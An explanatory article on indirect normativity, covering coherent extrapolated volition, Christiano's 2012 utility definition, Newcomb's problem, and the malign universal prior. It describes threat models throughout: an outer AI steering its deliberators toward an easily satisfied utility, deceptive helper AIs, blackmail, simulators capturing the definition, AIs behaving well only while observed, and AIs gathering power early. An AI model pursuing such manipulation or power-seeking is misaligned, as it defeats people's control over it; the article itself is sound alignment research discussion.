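# Indirect normativity and adversarial content in an AI's utility function

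## Defining an AI's values by what people would conclude

Indirect normativity is an approach to giving an artificial intelligence (AI) its values. The designers describe a process in which people would reflect under ideal conditions, and they build the AI to pursue whatever those people would conclude, rather than a list of what is good. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on it. The approach is appealing because people who cannot state their values exactly, or who suspect that some are mistaken, can still refer to the conclusions they would reach with more knowledge and time.

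The same feature leaves the approach open to capture. If an AI's goal is whatever a certain deliberation would conclude, then anyone who controls that deliberation, or controls which deliberation the description refers to, controls the AI without having to break into the machine or change its code.

### Why not write the values down?

Theorists usually represent an agent's values with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. The agent tries to make this number as high as possible. When the result of an action is uncertain, the agent multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. Suppose a machine in charge of a reservoir can hold the water back, which is certain to give an outcome worth 6, or release it, which has an even chance of giving an outcome worth 10 or one worth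 0. Releasing the water has an expected utility of 5, so the machine holds it back. The calculation is the same wherever the numbers came from, so a machine that calculates perfectly will still bring about the wrong outcomes if its numbers are wrong.

Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* points out that a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, will do what it is programmed to do, which may not be what its makers intended. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) illustrates the problem with a "Golem Genie", which announces that it will return in fifty years to collect a set of moral principles and then enforce them literally, throughout the universe and for ever. If the principle is that only pleasure matters, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind capable of pleasure, each repeating one blissful experience. If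 it is to minimise human suffering, the genie painlessly kills everyone. If it is to satisfy human desires, the easiest method may be to rewire people until they want nothing except to lie on the ground. Rules do little better, because they conflict and leave cases uncovered. Even a single rule against harming humans gives no guidance when every option, including inaction, harms someone.

Muehlhauser and Helm offer these cases as prompts to intuition. The cases do not prove that no written list of values could work, but they do show that each familiar theory leaves out something people care about, and that a powerful and literal maximiser would find the omission. A superintelligent machine would probably understand what its makers meant, but it would not necessarily have that as its goal. A machine that maximises a number will keep doing so even after it has worked out that its makers intended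 something else.

Even copying people's present values into an AI perfectly would be a problem, because it would freeze those values. If engineers in 1750 had been able to fix a machine's values permanently, many would have included an acceptance of slavery. There is no strong reason to think the present generation is the first without moral errors that serious.

### Deferring to an idealised judgement

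Indirect normativity responds to both problems. *Superintelligence 14*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, describes it as specifying a way to specify what we value, which leaves the hard intellectual work to the AI. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of defining an AI's values by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Three terms distinguish the parts of this approach. The defining process is the hypothetical deliberation whose output fixes the AI's utility. The deliberators are the hypothetical people inside that process and anything they build there. The outer AI is the machine that acts in the real world to maximise the utility that the defining process fixes.

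The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) introduced in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with an example about a man called Fred and two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a plain sense Fred wants box B, since he would ask for it if he knew the facts, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. Fred's volition also depends on more than what he would want if he knew the facts. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but he actually hates Steve and believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred who had outgrown the hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

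The proposal applies the same treatment to everyone at once. The AI is to carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had become more the people we wished to be, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky admits that this wording is poetic, but he describes parts of the method fairly definitely. The AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. It considers how strong and clear those wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a faint, confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity may lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. Forbidding an outcome takes less agreement than bringing one about. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic to predict, the AI leaves the question pending and calls a programmer, or it suspends itself or shuts down.

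Nobody has turned this into a program. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, because it confused the procedure that should start an AI off with the kind of world that would be pleasant to live in. The wiki also lists the possibility that human values do not converge, however long people reflect. A person who hears the same arguments in a different order may reach different convictions, and then the question of what we would want has several answers. Defenders can accept this and say that any of those answers would be far better than a universe of blissful specks. That defence seems sound, provided that the answers differ by accident and not because somebody has manipulated them.

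The idealised conclusion could be what "good" means or only a useful guide to it. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* sets out the first view, that asking what is right means asking for the result of a logical function that extrapolates our present way of deciding. An engineer does not need to accept this view, because the proposal works as a design if the deliberators would reach a good conclusion, whatever makes it good.

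### Reasoning about a result without computing it

The AI can act without first carrying out the centuries of deliberation that define its goal, though people new to the idea often assume otherwise. It can hold well-founded beliefs about the result of that deliberation without ever computing it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the approach, compares the result to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 100, which is exactly defined but which no computer will ever find by counting. The prime number theorem, a standard result about how primes thin out, still puts the share of numbers below that limit that are prime at roughly one in 9 × 10^29.

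The outer AI stands in the same position towards the deliberators. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from the AI control blog of the researcher Paul Christiano, writes the utility of a possible world w as

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI then takes the action with the highest expected utility, given its uncertainty about both U and the world. For example, an AI considering whether to drain a marsh might give 80 per cent probability to the deliberators rating the result at 5 and 20 per cent to their rating it at −100, with 0 for leaving the marsh alone. Draining has an expected utility of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−100) = −16, so the AI leaves the marsh alone and perhaps looks for more evidence by talking to living people or reading history. New evidence changes the AI's beliefs about its goal, but not the goal itself.

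One risk is that an AI might decide that the best way to learn the result is to actually run a large part of the deliberation, using the world's resources to do it. A moderately sensible AI should predict that the deliberators would hate this, but it has to do so before it has the power to do the damage. The AI must also be able to reason about an abstract definition and connect it with evidence, such as what people around it say. Humans can do this, which is some reason to expect that a capable AI could too, but not proof.

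Coherent extrapolated volition describes its defining process only in ordinary English. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) replaces this description with a mathematical definition. Christiano presented it as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to a terrible outcome if pursued, though he did not consider it an adequate solution. Precision makes a definition easier to trust, but also easier to attack, because an opponent knows exactly what to control.

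### Adversarial content

Adversarial content is anything a definition picks out, contains or is influenced by that makes the resulting utility function serve an agent opposed to the aims of the people who wrote the definition. Several other failures look similar from outside, but they don't serve such an agent's purpose, and they need different remedies.

Honest error is the most common of these. Yudkowsky remarks that one could call a process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" even if it replaced Fred with a potted plant and decoded the waving of its leaves. An AI that obeyed the plant would do something absurd, but nobody would have gained by it. The content would be adversarial if a rival of Fred's had supplied the plant and wired its leaves to wave for his own candidate. The Golem Genie is also an example of honest error, because it does dreadful things by following poor instructions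 that no enemy wrote.

Precautions work better against honest mistakes than against an opponent. Honest mistakes are more or less random, so checking, averaging over many deliberators and allowing more time all tend to reduce them. An opponent looks for a gap that the precautions leave and puts all its effort there. A flaw that would do harm once in a million honest deliberations may do harm every time if an opponent can choose the circumstances.

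Vagueness is a different kind of failure, in which the definition does not give a single answer. Coherent extrapolated volition is vague about whose wishes count and how far to extrapolate them. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes a related objection to Christiano's version, arguing that a setting that looks technical, such as how long the deliberation runs, is a moral choice. A completely exact definition may still pick out the wrong thing. Vagueness can give an opponent something to exploit, but it may also do no harm beyond leaving an AI undecided.

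Finally, an AI may never adopt the goal its designers intended. Training might produce an AI that has some other aim and behaves well only while observed. That problem is serious, but it arises before the problem of adversarial content, which is a danger even when the outer AI is entirely faithful to its definition. Faithfulness then makes the danger worse, because the AI will carry out the opponent's wishes as diligently as it would have carried out its designers'.

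An opponent could corrupt the result in four ways. First, it may control what the definition picks out. For example, a definition that identifies a person by recorded data might fit a copy of that person that someone else is running and can manipulate. Second, it may interfere during the deliberation, for instance through a deceptive AI that the deliberators build to help them, or through a persuasive but unsound argument. Third, the outer AI may itself be the opponent. It aims for high utility, so if its behaviour can affect what the deliberators write down, it has a reason to steer them towards a utility that is easy to satisfy. Fourth, outsiders may threaten the deliberators. A threat here is a commitment to harm another agent unless it complies, where carrying out the harm also leaves the threatener worse off. A commenter on the LessWrong post *an argument against indirect normativity*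 warned that blackmail could let a remote attacker take over any AI whose designers had not prepared for it, and said the danger extends well beyond indirect normativity.

### Newcomb's problem

The last two of these routes involve influencing deliberators who are hypothetical, so neither the outer AI nor a blackmailer can send them a message. Explaining how anything could influence them requires some decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and in particular a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

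An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has already studied the agent. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor has now left, and the agent must choose.

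| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory tells an agent to compare what its actions would cause and to hold fixed everything they cannot affect. The contents of the box are already set. If the box is full with probability p, taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the causal reasoner takes both.

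Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, has the agent follow the policy that is best as judged before its observations, counting everything that depends on that policy. In Newcomb's problem, that includes the prediction. If the predictor is 99% accurate, a policy of taking only the opaque box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while a policy of taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The updateless agent therefore takes only the opaque box. With accuracy q, the policies break even where q × $1,000,000 = (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which gives q = 0.5005, so taking one box is the better policy even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

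An agent that simply treats its choice as evidence about the box would reach the same verdict here, so we need a variant to show what "before its observations" adds. In this variant, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if it expects the agent, on seeing a full box, to take that box alone. The agent can see the million, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents, and both the causal reasoner and the one who follows the evidence take both boxes. The updateless reasoner still leaves the $1,000, because it asks which policy does best over all the cases it might have met. Agents with its policy find the large box full 99 times in 100, compared with once in 100 for agents who would take both.

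Defenders of the causal view answer that the predictor is paying people to be irrational, and that once the money is in the box, refusing $1,000 is a mistake, even if a reputation for making it may be profitable. They can add that a causal reasoner who knew of the test in advance would commit itself to taking one box. The two sides disagree about whether an agent should regard only the physical effects of its act as depending on its choice, or also the conclusions that others have drawn from the kind of reasoner it is. UDT also needs an account of what would have been the case if a fixed piece of reasoning had come out differently, and nobody has a fully satisfactory one.

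The puzzle illustrates acausal influence, in which one agent's choice depends on another's through prediction or shared reasoning, with no signal passing between them. The predictor's decision about the million depends on the agent's policy, although the agent never contacts it. The predictor doesn't have to run a copy of the agent, either. In *acausal normalcy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, two agents reason about each other using arguments or formal proofs, which avoids an endless regress of simulations within simulations. Indirect normativity is practicable because it is possible to reason about what the deliberators would conclude without running them, but everyone else can do this too. An outsider can predict how the deliberators would respond to a threat, and the deliberators can reason about the outsider, or about the outer AI, and adjust what they write.

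Designers might hope to avoid choosing a decision theory themselves. Arbital's essay on indirect decision theory suggests scoring actions instead of worlds, so that U′(a) is how good one would judge the action a to be after reflection. The deliberators can then settle which decision theory is right along with everything else. The essay argues that they would need only as much insight into consequences as the AI has, since a consequence that the AI cannot anticipate will not guide it anyway. It concedes that the internal structure of a real AI may not allow such a neat transfer. The outer AI also needs some way of making decisions while it estimates what the deliberators would say. If it already takes acausal dependence into account, it is exposed to acausal influence before the deliberators have decided whether it should be.

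### The universal prior

An agent needs a prior, a starting assignment of probabilities, before it can weigh evidence. Defining a person precisely from recorded data also requires a prior, to rank the infinitely many descriptions that fit any finite record. The universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, ranks them by simplicity. It assigns probabilities to data by giving each program that could have produced the data a weight of 2^(−length), where length is the program's length in bits.

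Suppose that only two programs produce the data 01010101. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 13 bits long and prints 01 four times, then 1 forever. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the weights are 2^−10 = 1/1024 and 2^−13 = 1/8192, a ratio of eight to one. Scaled to add up to one, they become 8/9 and 1/9, which are the probabilities that the next digit is 0 or 1, respectively. If it is 1, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight.

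The full prior covers every program in some chosen programming language. No computer can calculate it exactly, but it has a definition that one can reason about. The choice of language somewhat changes the programs' lengths, and therefore their weights. Within a language, weight depends only on length, so a program that computes a whole world, with inhabitants who have plans of their own, gets the same weight as any other program of that length. Some writers argue that such inhabitants could exploit this.

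## Christiano's 2012 definition of a utility function

Christiano's definition has three parts. H is a mathematical model of one particular person's brain. T is an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory, which H uses through a terminal as a person would. U is the number that H finally returns, which the outer AI tries to maximise. The interaction between H and T is therefore the defining process, and H is the first of the deliberators.

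In the online discussion *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano later described this as two ideas. One is the box, in which designers seal a person off and model that person's behaviour. Bostrom called it the "crypt". The other is "explicit" extrapolation, which means finding out what a person would conclude by asking what they would actually do in a favourable environment. Christiano thought this second idea was probably more important. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI works out what people would want if they knew more, which requires some procedure for adding knowledge to a mind. Christiano's version does not need one, because an H who wants to know more has to learn it.

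### Finding H in a record

To define H, researchers record a large amount of data about a volunteer, such as brain scans or what she saw and how she responded. The definition then identifies H as the simplest program that reproduces the record. No real computer could find that program by trying every program in turn, but the definition only requires that the program exist.

This method needs a long record. Suppose an accurate model of the volunteer takes a million bits (a real one would take vastly more), while a program that merely plays back her recorded responses takes 10 bits per response plus perhaps 1,000 for the playback instructions. With 50,000 responses, the playback program is 501,000 bits long, so the universal prior favors it over the accurate model. With 200,000 responses, it is 2,001,000 bits long. The accurate model is then 1,001,000 bits shorter, so it has 2^1,001,000 times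 the weight under the universal prior. H has to respond to situations outside the record, and only the accurate model can do that.

A small error in a simulated brain may ruin its behaviour. *What is paul-boxing?* argues that this fragility helps the search rather than making it hopeless, because if a slightly wrong model soon makes bad predictions, the record quickly rules it out. This seems right for errors that affect the recorded behaviour. The argument is less reassuring about errors that would show only after centuries of reflection, since no record covers those.

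The simplest program that fits the data may also not be a model of a person. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already noted that if a deterministic universe has a short description, the best specification of a human's behaviour will consist essentially of that description. Describing the laws of physics might take far fewer bits than describing a brain. The search could then return a program that computes the whole universe and reads off what the volunteer did, and it is unclear what that program would do if connected to T. Defenders of the approach have treated separating the person from her surroundings as a problem that clever tricks could solve, but a trick has to work against every short program that fits the data.

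*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that technical settings are really moral choices. This applies to H too, since any simplification in a brain model becomes a decision about ethics. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, so perhaps a good model would leave it out. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, seems to be part of why people care about each other, so perhaps a good model needs hunger. The objection is strongest against a model that engineers build by hand. In Christiano's scheme, the search keeps whatever the record requires, and no engineer decides whether hunger matters. But engineers still decide what to record and whether H has a body while using T.

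They also choose the volunteer. One who couldn't get started would produce nothing useful, and nobody knows how much ability is enough. A cruel volunteer might produce something much worse. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* calls the volunteer a "philosopher-sovereign" and points out that even a perfect model could only predict the ethical views that one person would come to hold. The post suggests simulating many people, possibly everyone, and looking for a consensus, which would bring the scheme closer to Yudkowsky's.

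### What H does with T

T only runs the programs that H gives it, so it needs no intelligence. It could be specified using the standard definition of a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that mathematicians use to study computation, or a specification of the programming language Python running with unlimited memory. One critic feared that specifying T would be as hard as building a safe question-answering AI, because the computer might alter H to make something easier to explain, or might create suffering minds as it thinks. Those dangers apply to a machine that interprets requests, which T does not do. A manipulative assistant could appear inside T only if H or one of H's helpers wrote it.

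H starts alone with this computer. Christiano expected H to first create an extremely pleasant environment to work in and then a community to work with. The community might consist of copies of H, models of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. Together they would study what should be done, for as long as they liked and with any tools they could build.

A sceptic compared H's situation to being kidnapped and shut in a box for life to answer one obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. The prisoner might become mentally ill after ten years or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that H, unlike a prisoner, controls the surroundings and has unlimited resources. That answers the worry about boredom and resentment, but it makes H's first few decisions very important, because an inexperienced person has to design a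 home, and perhaps a society, from nothing. The design may change H's character, and small differences early on could lead to different conclusions.

Some of the expected steps also raise moral problems for H. A simulation of a world like Earth would contain all of that world's wars and famines, and a decent person might refuse to run it. Christiano mentioned that H could become more willing to run it after realising that a room with an infinitely powerful computer must be hypothetical. H would realise this soon, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

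H's total control over their surroundings is also a temptation. H might create an attractive companion, then further pleasures, and never return to the question. The danger is that H never answers, or answers only after becoming someone the original volunteer would not trust. Delay itself does no harm, because the outer AI reasons about the eventual answer instead of waiting for it.

Even deliberators who stay sane and diligent may not care about the interests of living people. If they conclude that egoism is correct, or that their own values are largely selfish, they might have the outer AI serve them, the hypothetical people in T, at the expense of the biological humans who built it. When a copy follows an instruction to pursue "my" interests, "my" refers to the copy. This objection applies to any scheme that asks idealised people what they want. Choosing a volunteer with little selfishness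 would reduce the problem but not remove it.

### Why U is a number

In Christiano's definition, the deliberators return a single number between 0 and 1, rather than an ordinary utility function that scores each possible outcome. U takes no inputs. Once the designers have specified H and T, its value is fixed in the same way as the thousandth digit of pi.

The outer AI can sensibly try to make U higher, even though U is a fixed number, because the deliberators can reason about the AI before deciding what number to return. With unlimited computing power, they can simulate worlds like ours, find the AI there, and watch what it does, including how it reasons about them. If they return a high number when the AI behaves well and a low one when it behaves badly, then U depends on the AI's behaviour even though no signal passes between them.

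Suppose the outer AI is deciding whether to consult the residents of a valley before building a dam there. It gives 70 per cent probability to the deliberators examining its choice and returning 0.9 if it consults the residents and 0.3 if it does not. Otherwise, it thinks, they will return 0.5 whatever it does. The expected value of U is then

- 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 if it consults them, and
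- 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.36 if it does not.

The AI consults the residents. U has only one true value, but the AI does not know what it is, and what the AI learns about its own choice is relevant to determining that value.

This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with the deliberators as the predictor. A causal decision theorist in the AI's position would treat U as fixed, since no physical act can change the result of a mathematical definition, so every action would score the same. The goal can therefore guide only an AI that takes acausal influence into account, as an updateless agent does. One can also see the arrangement as a trade between the outer AI, which cares only about what happens in the world of H and T, and the deliberators in that world, who care about ours but cannot affect it. The AI uses its power over our world to improve it, and the deliberators return a high number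 in exchange.

Because the program inside the definition returns a number, the designers don't have to decide in advance what a utility function should apply to. The deliberators may score possible worlds, whole histories or the AI's way of thinking. They might give a high number only if the outer AI thoroughly replaces itself with a different sort of agent, one they have had time to design properly. Christiano said the program could do anything before it returns the number, including simulate the original AI. A critic replied that this could not be right. He doubted that a single real number could express everything that matters when comparing alternatives. He also argued that any solution has to include the process of making observations, because nobody can draw up a self-contained map of the world beforehand. However, a simulation of the AI would include what the AI observes, so the objection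 about observation is much weaker if the deliberators can find the right AI among the many worlds they might simulate.

### The hash objection

None of this helps unless the outer AI can form sensible beliefs about U. Christiano argued that it can do so without understanding the exact form of U. If the AI can carry out any reasoning that people can, it will avoid whatever people suspect would be bad according to U. People can see that a decent person, after long reflection, would not want an AI to torture anyone, so the AI should be able to see it too.

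Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, used a thought experiment to attack the assumption about reasoning. A cryptographic hash turns a piece of data into a kind of fingerprint. Calculating the fingerprint from the data is easy, but the only known way to recover the data is to try candidates until one matches the fingerprint. Suppose the designers replace the brain data in the definition with its hash, made long enough that no other data share it. They also add an instruction to find the data that match the hash and then continue as before.

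The search has the same result as before, so H is the same person and U is the same number. The designers can still say that torture is probably bad according to U, because they remember whose brain they scanned, but an AI that has only the formal definition cannot. If the record were 256 bits long, there would be about 10^77 candidates to try, and brain data would be far longer. To the AI, the definition would refer to some unknown program that interacts with a computer and returns a number. This difference between the designers and the AI contradicts the argument's assumption that an AI could infer from the definition anything that people can conclude about U.

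Christiano's essay had already allowed for an AI that could not do this reasoning itself. Such an AI only needs to recognise that humans are very good at predicting other humans. It can then imitate how they do this, or ask them.

Wei Dai did not think either method would work at the start. The AI needs a usable model of a human before it can imitate human reasoning about people. He found it implausible that the AI could get one with the computing power it might begin with, perhaps within a factor of about a hundred of what an ordinary brain simulation needs. He admitted that this was an intuition and that he had no strong argument against an AI managing it from the unhashed data. As for asking, he wanted to know what the AI would ask and how anyone would answer, since nobody can define "torture" formally.

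The objection succeeds against the claim that a correct definition of U is enough, because two definitions can specify the same number but differ greatly in how much an AI can learn from them. It is weaker against an AI that can investigate the world. Such an AI could learn from the designers' notes where the hash came from. If it found a copy of the brain data on an old disk, it could compute the hash, confirm the match, and recover everything the original definition contained. The AI would have to treat these discoveries as evidence about a mathematical object, and also work out where its own utility function came from. Christiano had doubts about whether particular models of updateless decision theory could make such inferences. He expected a properly formulated version to do so, but said the question needed thought.

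Even an AI that will eventually understand U may do great damage before it discovers that the deliberators would object. While it knows almost nothing about U, it may reasonably gather resources and power, because these are useful for nearly any goal. One reply is that an AI clever enough to see that taking over the world would raise U is probably clever enough to see that it should do so without destroying anything. On that view, the AI is more likely to fail because it cannot work out how to do anything at all. Which of the two happens depends on the order in which the AI acquires its abilities, and the definition of U does not control that order.

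### Programs that never stop

U also has no obvious value if the deliberation never ends. For example, H could type in a program containing an infinite loop and wait for ever for the result. Christiano thought such an accident would be catastrophic and wanted to minimise its chance, but he said that a complete safety net would create unresolvable problems of self-reference.

On an ordinary computer, the user stops a program that has taken too long, without knowing whether it would have finished. The designers of T could do the same by cutting off any program after, say, a million years of running time. That would stop accidental infinite loops, but the deliberators will eventually want to run calculations of any length, and any fixed limit would rule some of these out.

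A perfect safeguard would be a checker that always correctly determines whether a program will stop, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker would therefore be wrong about that program.

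T exists only as a definition, so its designers could give it powers that no real computer has. One suggestion was to add an instruction that H could use to find out, in a single step, whether a program will stop. This would protect H from infinite loops in ordinary programs. But programs that use the new instruction can also loop forever, and by a version of Turing's argument, the instruction cannot give the right answer for all of them. Adding it would also make U harder for the outer AI to reason about, though perhaps not by much, since U is already so hard.

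The designers could also stipulate that U is 0 if the deliberation never ends. U would then have a definite value in every case, although no computer could always tell whether this clause applies. If the AI assigns the same probability p to endless deliberation whatever action the AI takes, the expected utility of each action is (1 − p) times what it would be if the deliberation were certain to end. This does not change the ranking of the actions, so a moderate risk of a loop would not harm the AI's decisions. It would be much worse if the AI could prove that the deliberation never ends, because every action would then score 0 and the goal would no longer give the AI any reason to treat people well.

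### Not terrible, and not adequate

Christiano claimed that maximising U would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, even if an AI pursued that goal without any caveats or restrictions. He called this standard the "not terrible" bar. The lack of restrictions makes it hard to meet. "Maximise pleasure" might be a tolerable instruction for an assistant that stops when people object, but it is a terrible goal for a machine that never stops. U has a better chance of meeting the bar because the deliberators can add the restrictions. If they think an AI should be cautious or should obey living people, they can return a high number only when it does.

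The word "obviously" makes the standard modest. A definition can meet it and still lead to disaster, provided nobody can point straight to the disaster, as anyone can with the smallest mind capable of pleasure. When Christiano presented the idea on LessWrong, he told readers that they would not want to run an AI with these values. He claimed that the idea's advantage was precision, since people could state their objections concretely and begin to deal with them.

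*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that even a nearly correct U would be dangerous because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that tracks a goal well in ordinary conditions tends to stop tracking it once someone maximises the measure. The deliberators might settle on a utility function that is better than similar ones but is not the best. Perhaps any reflective person would be drawn to the right answer, but according to the post, this is too uncertain to bet the future of sentient life on. The deliberators can at least read about Goodhart's law and refuse to reward extreme behaviour, but this reduces the danger only if they realise that they may be wrong.

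### Leaving the philosophy to H

Other critics thought the construction avoided the hard part of the problem. One compared it to solving global warming by building a city on the moon and giving its inhabitants the job. He summarized the scheme as two imaginary functions, one that creates a model of a researcher and another that has the model solve the problem. He said these functions hide everything difficult, since simulating a whole human brain is a huge task and anyone able to do it will probably already have non-human AI.

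He wanted researchers to study how people actually make decisions, work out how people would change that procedure if they improved it by their own standards, and build the result into an AI. For a worm, they would identify its decision procedure, combine the procedures of many worms, and then make the AI. The human case is far harder, but he saw no reason it should need simulated philosophers.

Part of this criticism is mistaken. The scheme needs no simulated researchers or vast computer, because the AI only has to reason about what H would do. People make educated guesses about what they will think tomorrow without simulating their own brains, and it would be odd if a powerful AI could not do something similar. The defenders also said that they had a possible way to delegate the problem, while nobody had a workable way to solve it directly. Christiano favored delegating it because he thought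 people facing a possible catastrophe should focus on surviving and leave whatever philosophy they can to someone with more time.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* calls the approach "kicking of the can down the road", because philosophers disagree about the method of ethics as well as its conclusions, and H inherits the disagreement. More time may or may not settle it. The post also notes that asking for a utility function at all assumes consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Having the deliberators return only a number loosens this assumption somewhat, since they can reward an AI for keeping promises or respecting rights whatever the results, but they still have to express their verdict as something for the AI to maximise.

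Some people also like the design because it leaves questions open. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, which concerns a rival proposal, preferred Christiano's because it is more agnostic about meta-ethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Christiano's designer can leave the theory of what morality is to H, whereas a designer who builds one in has to get it right before switching the AI on. The same commenter worried that people's moral views depend heavily on their environment and on contests for status. H leaves the volunteer's old contests behind, but a community inside T may well start new ones.

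### Where the definition is open to attack

Each of the four routes for adversarial content enters this construction at a particular place. The first enters through the search for H, which selects the simplest program that fits the record. Christiano had warned in 2011 that an agent with far greater resources might be simulating the person. In that case, someone other than the volunteer may control what the search finds.

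The deliberation can be corrupted inside T, after the search has found the right person. T will run any program, including a hostile mind that H builds by mistake or uses as an adviser.

The outer AI can influence the number when the deliberators choose it. For U to guide the AI, they have to take its behaviour into account, and an AI that can influence the number by behaving well may find other ways to influence it.

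Threats can also enter at the same point from agents who appear nowhere in the definition. Anyone who can predict what H would do under pressure can try to apply it. The commenter on *an argument against indirect normativity* who warned of blackmail thought a safe AI would need a "no-blackmail equilibrium", a stable way for agents to deal with each other in which no one gains from blackmail, and added that nobody yet knew how to describe one.

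## How simulators can control what the definition picks out

If the shortest program that reproduces the volunteer's record computes a whole universe, someone in that universe may have power over her. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano considered an agent with far greater resources that simulates the researchers' experiment to learn in advance what the volunteer will say. If this agent can also alter her surroundings, it controls the results, possibly without her noticing. He thought a different measure of simplicity might solve some of these problems, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

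A simulator is an agent that runs copies of a person, an AI or a world to influence what others infer or decide. A simulator who wanted to control the outer AI would copy the volunteer faithfully for the whole record, say 200,000 responses. The definition then connects the program to T, the computer with unlimited memory, and from response 200,001 onwards the simulator types the responses itself. It can use T to find our world and watch the AI, just as honest deliberators would, and then return a high number only if the AI serves the simulator.

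### Why the shortest route may pass through another world

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) uses a joke programming language to explain how a search for short programs can take such a roundabout path. Programmers must type each letter of a command ten times in a row, which makes long programs extremely long. But the language has one command that runs ordinary code placed between quotation marks. For nearly any task, the shortest program in the joke language is therefore that command followed by an ordinary program. If the joke language had a safety feature that ordinary code lacks, the shortest programs would bypass it.

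Xu then lists four programs that could predict what a person types next. One simulates her and her immediate surroundings, another the whole Earth, and a third the universe from its beginning. The last simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours. Because the universal prior does not depend on how long a program runs, a program that computes a universe from its simple beginning may be shorter than one that describes the Earth as it is today. If another universe has simpler laws than ours, the shortest description of the typist may be a program that simulates that universe, including its inhabitants' simulation of ours.

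Christiano made the general argument in a blog post in 2016. Its conclusion is that the universal prior is "malign", meaning that agents with their own aims control much of what it predicts when someone uses it for an important decision. The argument needs five premises:

1. Some very short programs compute worlds in which intelligent agents arise.
2. Some of those agents want to influence other worlds enough to spend resources on it.
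3. They can work out where somebody relies on the universal prior, and for what.
4. They can control data that a short program would read out of their world.
5. The program that does this is shorter than any honest program that fits the same data, and it keeps fitting until the decision arrives.

Most short programs may contain nobody, and most civilisations may have no interest in the project. One sufficiently simple and interested world is enough.

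### Simple worlds and their inhabitants

Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Programmers competing to write short code have fitted the rules into 6 bytes in one language. Xu allows 8 more bytes for a starting pattern inside an 8 × 8 square and 2 for a rule about which cell to read and when. That makes 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though he gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. He guesses that the facts identifying an important decision, made with a particular version of the prior, would take at least a million bytes.

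The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are the weak part of this estimate. An 8 × 8 square has 2^64 possible patterns, about 1.8 × 10^19, and nobody has shown that any of them produces intelligent life. Xu's evidence is that a pattern of 10 cells can grow for ever and that one of 12 cells can copy itself in a related game, but both behaviours are far simpler than a civilisation.

Life also has to evolve from the simple rules. If the program had to contain a description of intelligence, a program that pointed directly at the volunteer would probably be shorter. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) adds that life must probably evolve fairly quickly, because a pointer to a very late moment may take many bits. Some enormous numbers, such as 10^100, are short to write, so simulators could wait for a moment with a short description if they survived that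 long.

Influence over other worlds would give such a civilisation access to resources it could never reach physically, but studying those worlds takes computing power that it could use in other ways, such as running happy copies of its own people. Xu replies that the research takes a roughly fixed amount of computing power and might influence many worlds.

Rival civilisations might also cancel each other out by pushing the same decision in different directions. But weight halves with every extra bit of description, so the simplest interested civilisation may outweigh all its rivals. Even if a hundred rivals had equal weight, each could act with a probability of 1 per cent and expect about a hundredth of the resources, which may be plenty. Christiano made the related argument that if few civilisations interfere with the prior, each of them gains a lot of influence, so more should join in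 until manipulation accounts for most of the weight.

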